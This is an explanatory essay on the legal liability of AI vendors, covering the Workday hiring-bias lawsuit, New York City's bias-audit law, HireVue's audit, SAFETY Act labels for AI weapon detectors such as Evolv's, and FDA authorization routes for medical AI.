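Insurance covers a vendor's liability but does not remove it. If an insured agent harms someone, the victim can still sue the vendor and has to prove the same things as if the vendor were uninsured. The insurer may pay for the vendor's lawyers and any judgment, up to the policy limit. The vendor pays whatever falls within its deductible, above the limit or under an exclusion, and its next premium will probably rise.

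How much a buyer can recover depends on its contract as well as the vendor's insurance policy. The logistics firm that lost $5 million when its rebooking agent failed had agreed to cap the vendor's liability at $200,000. A $50 million liability policy would not ordinarily get the firm more than that, because that is all the vendor owes. The policy helps mainly by ensuring that the money is there if the vendor goes bankrupt. To recover more, the firm would have to negotiate a higher cap, which an insured vendor may be more willing to accept.

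Insurance can be more valuable for people outside the contract. A worker who wins $3 million from a small startup may collect almost nothing if the startup has no insurance. But the policy must cover physical injury, and the cover reported for ElevenLabs is for financial losses and data leaks. The forklift vendor would have to check its general liability policy for an AI exclusion before assuming that it covers a crushed foot.

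The vendor could not use the insurance policy to prove that it had been careful, because Rule 411 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars the use of liability insurance to show whether someone acted negligently. A jury might hear about the test results, though, and like any audit report, they could help or hurt the vendor.

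## Workday and the auditing of hiring tools

Test results can hurt a vendor in court as easily as help it, and some vendors would rather not show them. In 2026 Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, persuaded a federal court that it did not have to give certain bias tests to job applicants suing it. The applicants allege that Workday's AI discriminates against people who are Black, disabled or over 40. Workday has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers how it manages AI, but the lawsuit is about how its tools affected applicants.

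### The lawsuit

Derek Mobley, the first plaintiff, is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 and got none of them. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company. He sued Workday rather than the employers in February 2023.

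Workday replied that it only supplies software, whereas the federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In July, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday does not find workers for employers. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. But she let other claims proceed, because the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of their hiring to its software.

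Lin explained the need for this rule with a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and its customers don't know. The customers didn't intend to discriminate, so if the law doesn't cover the vendor, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin did not extend the rule to every vendor, though. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age, the spreadsheet's maker would not be liable. A vendor risks liability when its product takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

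In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them without recommending them, and either passed that result to the employer or rejected them automatically. Workday had objected that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. The standard at this stage is low, and the order's main effect was to let the plaintiffs notify other applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined the action.

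Workday also argued that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin used Workday's sales material as evidence against this, quoting its website, which advertised "equitable, AI- and ML-driven job recommendations". Lin also noted that one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well each applicant fits the job, from "strong" to "low".

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the collective and to refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the two filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday contends that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined, and that recruiters at each employer made the decisions. It adds that the applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500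 that had not.

That last argument at least concerns the tools' effect, but applicants' recollections are a poor way to measure it, and better evidence is scarce. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include age, so their expert did not analyze it. Almost four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the tools disadvantage older applicants. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

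The age claim could also fail on a point of law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over a practice's effects alone. Lin has allowed the applicants' claim, and in July 2026 Workday failed to get permission for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

### Workday's certificates

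Workday (2025) announced two safety labels twenty-seven days after the order on the collective action. Schellman had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, and Coalfire, a cybersecurity company, had attested that Workday's practices were in line with NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. In its press release, Workday calls both labels "certifications" and "accreditations", although accreditation is a higher body's approval of a certifier.

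Workday said this step "directly addresses any concerns" about how it identifies and reduces AI's risks to human rights and safety. In a blog post, it added that the evaluations validated its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing". That wording refers to a commitment, and the headline claims of both announcements concern Workday's governance program, but a hiring manager might conclude that an outsider had tested the tools for fairness. Neither announcement includes information on how any tool treats older applicants or any other group.

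The labels don't help buyers choose between vendors either. Dayforce, which also sells personnel software, announced the same two labels in *Trustworthy AI* (2026), so comparing labels wouldn't show an employer which company's software treats applicants more fairly.

Neither the court nor either side in the lawsuit appears to have relied on Workday's labels. Lin's two main rulings, of July 2024 and May 2025, came before the announcement, and published accounts of the later disputes don't mention the labels. The case file contains about 450 numbered entries, so a passing reference could have gone unnoticed. But Workday has little reason to cite the labels, because its main defense is that employers made the decisions. Proof that it carefully manages the risks of AI screening would not support that defense, and might suggest that the screening matters.

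### The bias tests

Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, and the plaintiffs asked for the code, data and results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the request in May 2026. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Workday said that its lawyers had selected the data and that the tests were for legal advice. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected the requested material.

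The plaintiffs argued that Workday should not be able to hide the results of bias testing it had publicized in an "AI Fact Sheet." They also argued that it had shown an external auditor its 2023 test data for Spotlight, another screening tool. Beeler decided that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit did not waive the privilege. Lin let the decision stand on June 24, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*.

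Workday probably can't keep the results of its bias tests confidential and also use them in its defense. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that advises defendants, warns that a company may have to hand over its test data if it argues in court that the tests found no bias.

Certification could make it harder for a company to withhold its risk assessments as legal advice, because the assessments that ISO/IEC 42001 requires are for managers and auditors. If Workday told a jury that its certificate proved it had dealt with bias, the plaintiffs would ask to see the assessments behind it.

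Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* advises employers buying these tools to ask vendors how they test for bias and to get promises about discrimination into the contract. A vendor that tested under legal privilege risks losing that privilege if it shows the results to thousands of customers. Its lawyers may therefore prefer to send the certificate, though the vendor could also commission a separate test for customers to read.

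### What a disparate-impact claim measures

With the intentional-discrimination claims gone, Mobley's main federal theory is disparate impact, meaning that a practice falls more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent. The plaintiffs must identify the practice, show a significant effect on that group, and prove that the practice caused the effect. These elements don't depend on how careful Workday was. A certificate would have been more relevant under Colorado's former AI law, which imposed a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

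The usual rough test for adverse impact comes from federal guidelines issued in 1978. It compares each group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

As an invented example, suppose a screening tool advances 300 of 1,000 applicants to an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Rate | Ratio to the higher rate |
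|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 155 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 145 | 29% | 0.94 |
| White | 600 | 186 | 31% | 1.00 |
| Black | 400 | 114 | 28.5% | 0.92 |
| Under 40 | 700 | 252 | 36% | 1.00 |
| 40 and over | 300 | 48 | 16% | 0.44 |

The tool passes easily for sex and race. Combining the two wouldn't reveal a problem either: if the tool advanced 32% of white men and 27.5% of Black women, the ratio would be 0.86. But if older applicants had advanced at the same rate as younger ones, 108 of them would have reached an interview instead of 48. Perhaps the tool gives extra points for software that became popular only recently. Because the older applicants include men and women of both races in similar proportions, their low rate hardly affects the other comparisons, and an auditor who never sorted the applicants by age would miss the disparity.

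The ratio is only a guide. If ten older people apply, one decision can push it above or below the threshold. With very large numbers, the ratio can pass even when the tool rejects many more people from one group. If two groups of 100,000 apply and the tool advances 50% of one and 45% of the other, the ratio is 0.90, but 5,000 fewer people from the second group get through. The guidelines allow a smaller gap to count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. They also don't cover age discrimination, so in an age case a ratio of 0.44 would be strong evidence, but no official threshold would apply.

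In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that Black candidates who had failed a written test for promotion could sue even if the overall outcome was fair. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates had passed the test, a ratio of 0.68. The state argued that the outcome was fair because it then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. By the Court's logic, an employer can't defend a screening tool just by showing that its final hires are diverse.

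A defendant can still win after the plaintiffs prove a disparate effect. In race and sex cases, it can show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. In age cases, it can show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Under federal rules, the considerations relevant to the age defense include whether the employer assessed the effect on older workers and tried to reduce the harm, so evidence of good management is most likely to help there. But Workday would still need evidence about the particular tool, such as whether people with high scores do the job better, which a management-system certificate doesn't provide.

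State law may further limit an employer's defenses. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. An employer there would be unwise to rely on blaming the software, even if it is certified.

### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires the kind of measurement that Workday's certificate lacks. An employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, but a vendor can commission an audit and offer it to customers.

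The auditor calculates the same kind of ratio as in the example above, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an assessment and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women are interviewed at a quarter of the men's rate.

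The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Mobley sued. It also doesn't test whether high scorers make good employees. An auditor may exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids unreliable figures but leaves small minorities out of the results. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, even if its own applicants are quite different.

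Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although publishing it would give applicants evidence for a discrimination suit. A vendor that says its tool "passed" the audit can mean only that the tool met some other benchmark, such as the four-fifths rule.

A good audit result doesn't protect anyone from being sued. The law expressly preserves candidates' right to go to court and the powers of the city's human rights commission. In a case about race or sex, the employer could offer favorable ratios as evidence that the tool had no unlawful effect, but it couldn't use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that way. The ratios would be accurate but irrelevant in the age example.

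### How many employers complied

When the law was new, few employers published the documents it required. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgment, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer that gives a score no more weight than other factors may fall outside the law. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and they need not publish that decision. An outsider who finds no audit report therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, is exempt, or doesn't use such a tool. Wright and colleagues called this "null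 compliance".

The study describes an earlier period, but a later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found that the city was doing little to resolve the uncertainty. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, it misrouted 75% of their calls about hiring tools.

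The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. Some of these may not be violations, because the auditors, like the students, had some trouble telling which tools the law covers. Still, a gap that large suggests the department's review wasn't very thorough.

Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that continued for a year could cost nearly $550,000. That should persuade most employers to buy an audit, if they expected anyone to check. But there were only two complaints in two years, so a cautious lawyer might reasonably worry more about publishing a bad ratio than about publishing nothing.

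### HireVue's outside audit

Some vendors commissioned audits before any law required them. In January 2021 HireVue, which sells video interviews and job assessments, announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil's consulting firm. HireVue quoted ORCAA's conclusion that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But ORCAA had examined only ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, so its conclusion didn't cover assessments that HireVue customized for particular employers, or older applicants for senior jobs.

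The audit also didn't address facial analysis, the feature that had attracted the most criticism. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had complained to the FTC about HireVue's use of software to analyze candidates' faces. HireVue announced alongside the audit that it had stopped including facial analysis in new assessments. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, argued in Fast Company that the audit report didn't support a general claim that HireVue's assessments were unbiased.

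HireVue presented the audit as part of a commitment to transparency and let people download the report. It said facial analysis no longer improved its predictions enough to justify the concern it caused. Both points deserve some credit, since no American law then required an outside audit, and an auditor has to start with some part of a large product. HireVue could have avoided most of the criticism by naming the audited assessments in the same sentence as the conclusion.

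The audit has not kept HireVue out of legal disputes. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a discrimination complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman whom Intuit had turned down for a promotion after a video interview. HireVue called the complaint baseless and said Intuit had not used its AI assessment in that interview. The audit is relevant to the complaint only if Intuit did use the assessment, in which case investigators will need to know how the software handles deaf applicants' speech.

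## AI weapon detectors and the federal SAFETY Act

Companies that sell AI weapon detectors to schools and stadiums can get a SAFETY Act label from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that limits their liability in court, unlike HireVue's audit, which came from a consulting firm and carried no legal protection. The limit covers only claims from an attack that the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined to be terrorism, so it does not protect a vendor whose scanner misses a knife in an ordinary school stabbing.

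### What the Act gives

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001, so that fear of lawsuits would not keep useful anti-terrorism products off the market. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provides the full text in *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2002). DHS can approve a product at two main levels, Designation and Certification, and a product needs Designation to get Certification. DHS's *Benefits To Your Company* also describes a developmental designation for products still being tested, which gives the same benefits as Designation but typically lasts three years instead of five.

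| | Ordinary crime | Declared terrorism, Designation | Declared terrorism, Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court | State or federal | Federal only | Federal only |
| Punitive damages | Possible | None | None |
| Most the seller pays | No limit under the Act | The insurance DHS requires | Possibly nothing |
| Whom victims can sue, besides the attackers | Anyone legally at fault | The seller only | The seller only |

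DHS may not require more insurance than the seller can buy without unreasonably distorting the product's price. For example, if DHS required $20 million of insurance and a bomb at a stadium caused $300 million in losses, the scanner's maker would owe at most $20 million, or less than 7% of the total. The court also subtracts from victims' awards whatever they receive from other sources because of the attack, and people without physical injuries get nothing for emotional distress.

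The victims can't make up the difference by suing the stadium. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* explains that buyers are exempt because only the seller can be sued over an approved product. That exemption is a strong selling point, but the Act also requires sellers and their customers to waive claims against each other for losses from the attack. A stadium that had to close for a month could not recover its lost income from the scanner's maker.

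Certification adds a presumption that the government contractor defense applies. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Glossary*, this defense ordinarily shields companies that build products to the government's specifications and warn the government of known hazards. The Act extends the defense to sales to private customers. Before certifying a product, DHS reviews its design and decides whether it will perform as intended and is safe for its intended use. The seller does the safety and hazard analyses and gives them to DHS.

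A claimant can overcome this presumption only by showing that the seller acted fraudulently or with willful misconduct in giving information to DHS. Proof that the scanner was badly designed would not be enough, so the presumption is much stronger than an ordinary rebuttable one.

Designation is easier to misread because only some of the Act's seven criteria for it concern how well the product works, such as demonstrated effectiveness and scientific studies. Others concern whether the seller faces extraordinarily large liability and whether it would keep the product off the market without the Act's protection. The Act sets no minimum detection rate.

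### Who decides what counts as terrorism

The SAFETY Act defines terrorism broadly. An act of terrorism must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (or to certain American ships and aircraft elsewhere), and involve weapons or methods designed or intended to cause "mass destruction, injury or other loss". The definition doesn't include a political motive, so a mass shooting without one might qualify. But an act counts only if the Secretary determines that it meets these requirements.

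The best-known attempt to use the Act in court followed the Las Vegas shooting of October 1, 2017, when a gunman in the Mandalay Bay hotel killed 58 people at a concert below. Victims threatened thousands of legal actions against the hotel's owner, MGM Resorts. In July 2018 MGM sued many of them first, asking federal courts to declare that the Act protected it.

MGM argued that, as a customer of Contemporary Services Corporation, it shared the liability protection that came with that company's DHS certification. Contemporary Services had provided security at the concert, and its website boasted of the "highest level of certification" from DHS, according to The Nevada Independent.

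MGM's argument had two problems. ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* reported that DHS had not designated the shooting a terrorist attack and that MGM wanted a judge to decide the question. Locaria, a lawyer quoted by Venable (2018), thought letting a judge decide probably conflicted with the statute, which gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The guards certified under the Act had also protected the concert, whereas the victims were complaining about security at the hotel. Brian Finch, another lawyer, told the ABA Journal that MGM was drawing "far too broad of a circle" around the Act.

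No judge ruled on either point. MGM dropped its suits after more than 18 months of mediation, according to JD Supra. JURIST's *MGM Resorts reach settlement with Las Vegas shooting victims* (2020) reports that a Nevada judge approved an $800 million settlement in which MGM acknowledged no liability and its insurers paid $751 million. Insurance covered about 94% of the settlement. If the SAFETY Act affected that amount, it did so as a bargaining threat.

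The Act's protections had not been tested in court by December 2015, according to National Law Review's *OSAI Issues Guidance on Government Contractor Defense for Certified Anti-terror Technologies* (2015), and Finch called MGM's case the first test. So the Act went at least 17 years without a court ruling on its protections. It is unclear whether any court has ruled on them since, so a vendor can show customers the Act's generous terms but would have trouble citing a case in which they saved anyone money.

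### The shooting at Antioch High School

Omnilert sells software that looks for guns in video from a building's existing cameras. In 2023, Nashville's school district approved a contract for the software worth more than $1 million, according to AI Directory's *Nashville school shooting survivor sues AI gun detection vendor*. On January 22, 2025, the software did not detect the handgun of a 17-year-old who opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself.

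AI Directory reports that the district later explained that the shooter had not come close enough to a camera for an "accurate read". The software did raise alerts about guns people drew after the first shots, according to WPLN's *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, so it was evidently switched on and able to recognize a gun. It may have worked as designed and still missed the shooter's gun. A school can't judge that risk unless the vendor tells it how close a gun has to be to a camera.

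Nine weeks after the shooting, Omnilert (2025) announced that its product had received "full SAFETY Act Designation". The word "full" suggests the product may already have held a developmental designation, but its status on the day of the shooting is unclear.

Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, sued Omnilert and a local company, System Integrations, in a Tennessee state court on May 1, 2026, as NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports. He alleges that Omnilert suggested its product could help prevent school shootings without clearly warning that it could miss guns. SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief* describes the failure-to-warn claim as potentially the most consequential, because it could succeed even if the software worked as designed. Omnilert had not yet answered the complaint when WPLN reported on it.

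To use the Act, Omnilert would need a designation that covered its software on January 22, 2025. The designation it announced in March probably came too late, though an earlier developmental designation would give the same protections. The Secretary would also have to determine that the shooting was terrorism, and does not appear to have done so. The shooting was plainly unlawful and harmful, but it is less clear whether one student with a handgun was using a weapon designed or intended to cause the kind of loss the Act describes.

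If the Secretary did make that determination, Henin would have to sue in federal court, could not win punitive damages, and could collect no more than the amount of insurance Omnilert is required to carry. Without that determination, his case proceeds under ordinary state law, and the label is at most evidence.

ZeroEyes, a rival of Omnilert, also has a SAFETY Act designation. The company's co-founder said in Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers* that it limits liability for clients, including schools, after "some sort of act related to terrorism". That is a fair summary, but the restriction to terrorism is easy to miss. A school board that buys gun detection is mostly worried about a student with a gun, and it could easily assume that the protection covers such an attack even if it is unrelated to terrorism.

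### What Evolv told schools about its scanner

Evolv makes Express, a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to judge the size, shape and composition of hidden objects. Its attraction is that visitors can keep walking without emptying their pockets. DHS gave Express a SAFETY Act designation in March 2022. In its announcement, Evolv wrote that designated products had gone through review to "meet and/or exceed the DHS' performance standards", and its chief executive said the designation further supported the effectiveness of its technology. The designation is still part of the sales pitch. In a sales sheet distributed by a reseller, Evolv (2026) mentions it right after stating that the company has scanned billions of people.

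In November 2024 the FTC accused Evolv of deceiving customers by claiming that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and cut labor costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and more than 800 of them had its scanners.

According to the complaint, Express missed a seven-inch knife at a school in October 2022, and someone stabbed a student with it. Officials then raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means the scanner flagged half of all students without weapons, staff at a school of 1,000 would have to check about 500 students every morning, which would remove most of the advantage over a metal detector. In 2023, Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to catch more knives, but warned that it would still miss some and might require more staff. The company also advised schools to add conveyor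 belts for harmless items.

False alarm rates depend heavily on the setting and on what people carry, so accuracy measured at a stadium would be a poor guide to accuracy at a school. During a trial in the New York subway, Evolv's scanners produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans, about 4%, and found no guns, according to the digital-rights group EFF. Students bring laptops and binders, which Evolv Express often mistook for weapons. NBC Chicago reported that scanners for five high schools in Rockford, Illinois, which cost the school district more than $2.5 million, found five knives but repeatedly reacted to laptops.

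The FTC's second charge concerned a private test report. Ferguson (2024) writes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that Evolv advertised testing by a "fully independent third party", the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. According to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment and worked with the center to remove negative information from the report. It had also sponsored lunches at the center's conferences.

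Some negative results became public anyway. In a 2021 test at a soccer stadium in Columbus, Ohio, the scanners missed two small handguns and detected knives only 58% of the time, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. A test report quoted by the watchdog group Truth in Advertising recommended "full-transparency to potential customers". A school that knew the 58% figure could have searched bags by hand as well, or bought something cheaper.

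Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *FTC*. This has some merit, since the case was about what Evolv had said, and a scanner that finds most guns may be worth having even if it misses knives. Some customers agreed. Cera and Koppelman's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quotes one who hoped to buy more systems, though their outlet has ties to investors.

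### The order and the right to cancel

A federal court entered the agreed order on December 5, 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it paid no fine. The terms attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bar Evolv from making misleading claims about any product's detection of weapons, false alarms, speed, labor costs, test results or use of AI. The ban covers implied claims, including those made through a product name or an endorsement. Before making any claim on these subjects, Evolv must have reliable evidence that it is true, produced objectively by qualified people using methods accepted in their profession.

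Evolv also had to let schools and districts that signed contracts between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023 cancel them within 60 days of receiving a notice. This excluded any that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. The FTC may have reasoned that the excluded customers had a better chance to evaluate the scanners, though a district that buys 15 at once hasn't necessarily tested any.

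A school that cancelled avoided future payments but got no refund. For example, a school that signed a four-year contract in January 2023 at $50,000 a year and cancelled after two years would have avoided paying $100,000, but would not have recovered the $100,000 it had already paid. The order also included no compensation for the student who was stabbed, who would have to bring a separate claim.

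Every school with this right signed after DHS approved Express, so Evolv could have shown all of them the label. The number of schools that took it into account is unknown.

Even this limited remedy divided the FTC. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, pointed out that the contracts gave schools no right to cancel, so a school that left early would ordinarily have owed all the remaining fees. She argued that the FTC had no power to rewrite the contracts. Ferguson thought the remedy was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from collecting future payments. A regulator might not go that far again, so it would be safer for a buyer to negotiate a right to cancel if the scanner fails an agreed test.

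### When a true label misleads

Under the FTC's long-standing test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. The agency considers the overall impression, including anything important the seller left out. It doesn't have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone was hurt. A seller also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and safety claims usually need solid evidence.

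A literally true statement can fail this test. TRUSTe's claim to recheck its clients every year was false. So was Evolv's claim that the British government had tested and approved its product, according to a BBC report cited in Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*. "SAFETY Act designated" is accurate, though a school principal who reads it beside a promise of weapons detection may conclude that the federal government found that Express reliably catches knives. Evolv would need evidence for that impression, and the designation doesn't supply it.

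The FTC doesn't appear to have challenged Evolv's use of the SAFETY Act label, since neither its announcement nor the order mentions the Act. But the order's ban on misleading implied claims is broad enough to cover that use. The label itself remains valid, and DHS lists Express as approved until March 31, 2027.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Approved Technologies* list would have helped a skeptical buyer. It describes Evolv's Express as a "non-conventional Walk-Through Metal Detector" for finding "metal-based weapons". Evolv had insisted that Express was not a metal detector, a claim the FTC's complaint called "solely a marketing distinction", as EFF reports. The list also shows that Garrett, which makes conventional metal detectors, has Certification for one of its models. Evolv advertises only Designation for Express, so one of the older machines it promised to improve on has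 stronger legal protection. The list gives no detection rate for either company's products.

Omnilert's announcement carries a similar risk. The company says that recognition under the Act "is only given to effective anti-terrorism products and services". Effectiveness is among the criteria, so the claim is defensible, but a school could take it to mean that the software will detect a gun in its cafeteria. Evolv has become more careful. When a second product, a bag scanner, received designation in June 2026, Evolv (2026) said only that the Act "may provide certain liability protections", subject to conditions. It didn't mention the condition a school most needs to know, which is that the Secretary must first declare an attack to be terrorism.

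On a page about outside testing, Evolv acknowledges that there is "no universal standard for weapons detection", which is hard to reconcile with its 2022 remark about DHS's performance standards. Evolv lists several outside tests there, including one by a DHS laboratory in 2025, and says it can share one of the reports with prospective customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A school should ask for that report and check which knives the scanner found and at what sensitivity setting.

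## Medical AI and FDA authorization

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give an AI vendor stronger liability protection than the SAFETY Act does, because the protection doesn't depend on a declared terrorist attack. If a medical device has premarket approval, federal law blocks most state-law claims by injured patients. But only about 1% of the AI devices on the FDA's public list have this approval. Nearly all the others have a lesser authorization, called clearance, which generally leaves patients free to sue.

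### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate) and class III (high). Most AI devices are in class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

Class II devices usually go through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. For example, a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans could get clearance by comparison with an earlier program that does the same job.

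This comparison doesn't always involve a study of how well the software performs. According to RAPS (2025), a regulatory affairs society, Siontis and colleagues examined the public documents for 903 AI devices. For almost a quarter of them, the documents stated that nobody had done a performance study.

De Novo classification is for a new type of device that has no predicate but is not risky enough for class III. The FDA sets "special controls" for the type, such as required tests and label contents, and the maker must submit scientific evidence that these controls provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In 2018 the FDA used this route to authorize IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reviewing the image. Once authorized, a De Novo device can serve as the predicate for later 510(k) applications.

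Premarket approval applies to class III devices and requires the most evidence. The manufacturer submits data from clinical investigations, including adverse reactions and complications, and an outside panel reviews the first device of its kind.

The FDA publishes a list of AI devices but doesn't count them by authorization route. Laurent (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, counted the devices on each route using the submission numbers on the list as of September 5, 2026.

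| Route | Main evidence | AI entries | Can patients sue under state law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Comparison with an existing device | 1,553 (96.2%) | Generally yes |
| De Novo | Evidence that special controls are adequate | 40 (2.5%) | Courts disagree |
| Premarket approval | Clinical investigations | 21 (1.3%) | Mostly no |

Sales staff may use "FDA approved" for all three types of FDA authorization, so a hospital should ask for the submission number to find out which type a product has. The number starts with K for clearance, DEN for De Novo and P for premarket approval.

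### Why the route decides the right to sue

The federal Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety or effectiveness requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has decided what counts as a federal requirement and whether a jury's verdict counts as a state one.

In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let a patient's claims proceed over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared under 510(k). The pacemaker had failed, and she had needed emergency surgery. The FDA had decided only that the device was equivalent to an older one. It had not required any particular design, so a jury that found the design defective would not be contradicting the FDA. The Court noted that an average 510(k) review took 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

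*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a heart catheter with premarket approval that burst while a doctor was using it to open a patient's artery. The Court ruled eight to one for the manufacturer. It reasoned that premarket approval does impose requirements specific to the device, because the FDA reviews that device's safety and the maker must then build it almost exactly as approved. The Court also treated a jury verdict as a requirement, since a company that must pay damages over one design has a reason to choose another. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that the ruling blocks claims of strict liability, negligence and breach of implied warranty to the extent that they demand more than the FDA did.

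Suppose the stroke program misses a bleed because the vendor set its alarm threshold too high. If the program has premarket approval, the vendor can reply that the FDA approved that threshold, and a judge would probably dismiss the claim before trial. If it has 510(k) clearance instead, the patient's case continues, and the clearance is ordinarily only evidence that the vendor took care.

Clearance remains weak protection against liability, though device makers keep contesting *Lohr*. In July 2026, a federal court in Florida let a patient's design claim proceed against Coloplast, which makes surgical mesh. Coloplast argued that it couldn't change the design without a new FDA clearance. The court replied that the company could have chosen a safer design before it first applied for clearance. Yeary (2026), writing on a blog by lawyers who defend device makers, objects that a claim should concern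 the product as sold, not an alternative that nobody built. Yeary also argues that later Supreme Court decisions have undermined most of *Lohr*'s reasoning, but concedes that *Lohr* is still binding.

### What a patient can still claim

*Riegel* still allows "parallel" claims, in which the state-law duty matches a federal one. If the FDA approved a battery that lasts five years and the maker shipped one that lasts two, a patient can sue over the difference, because state law would require nothing the FDA hadn't already required.

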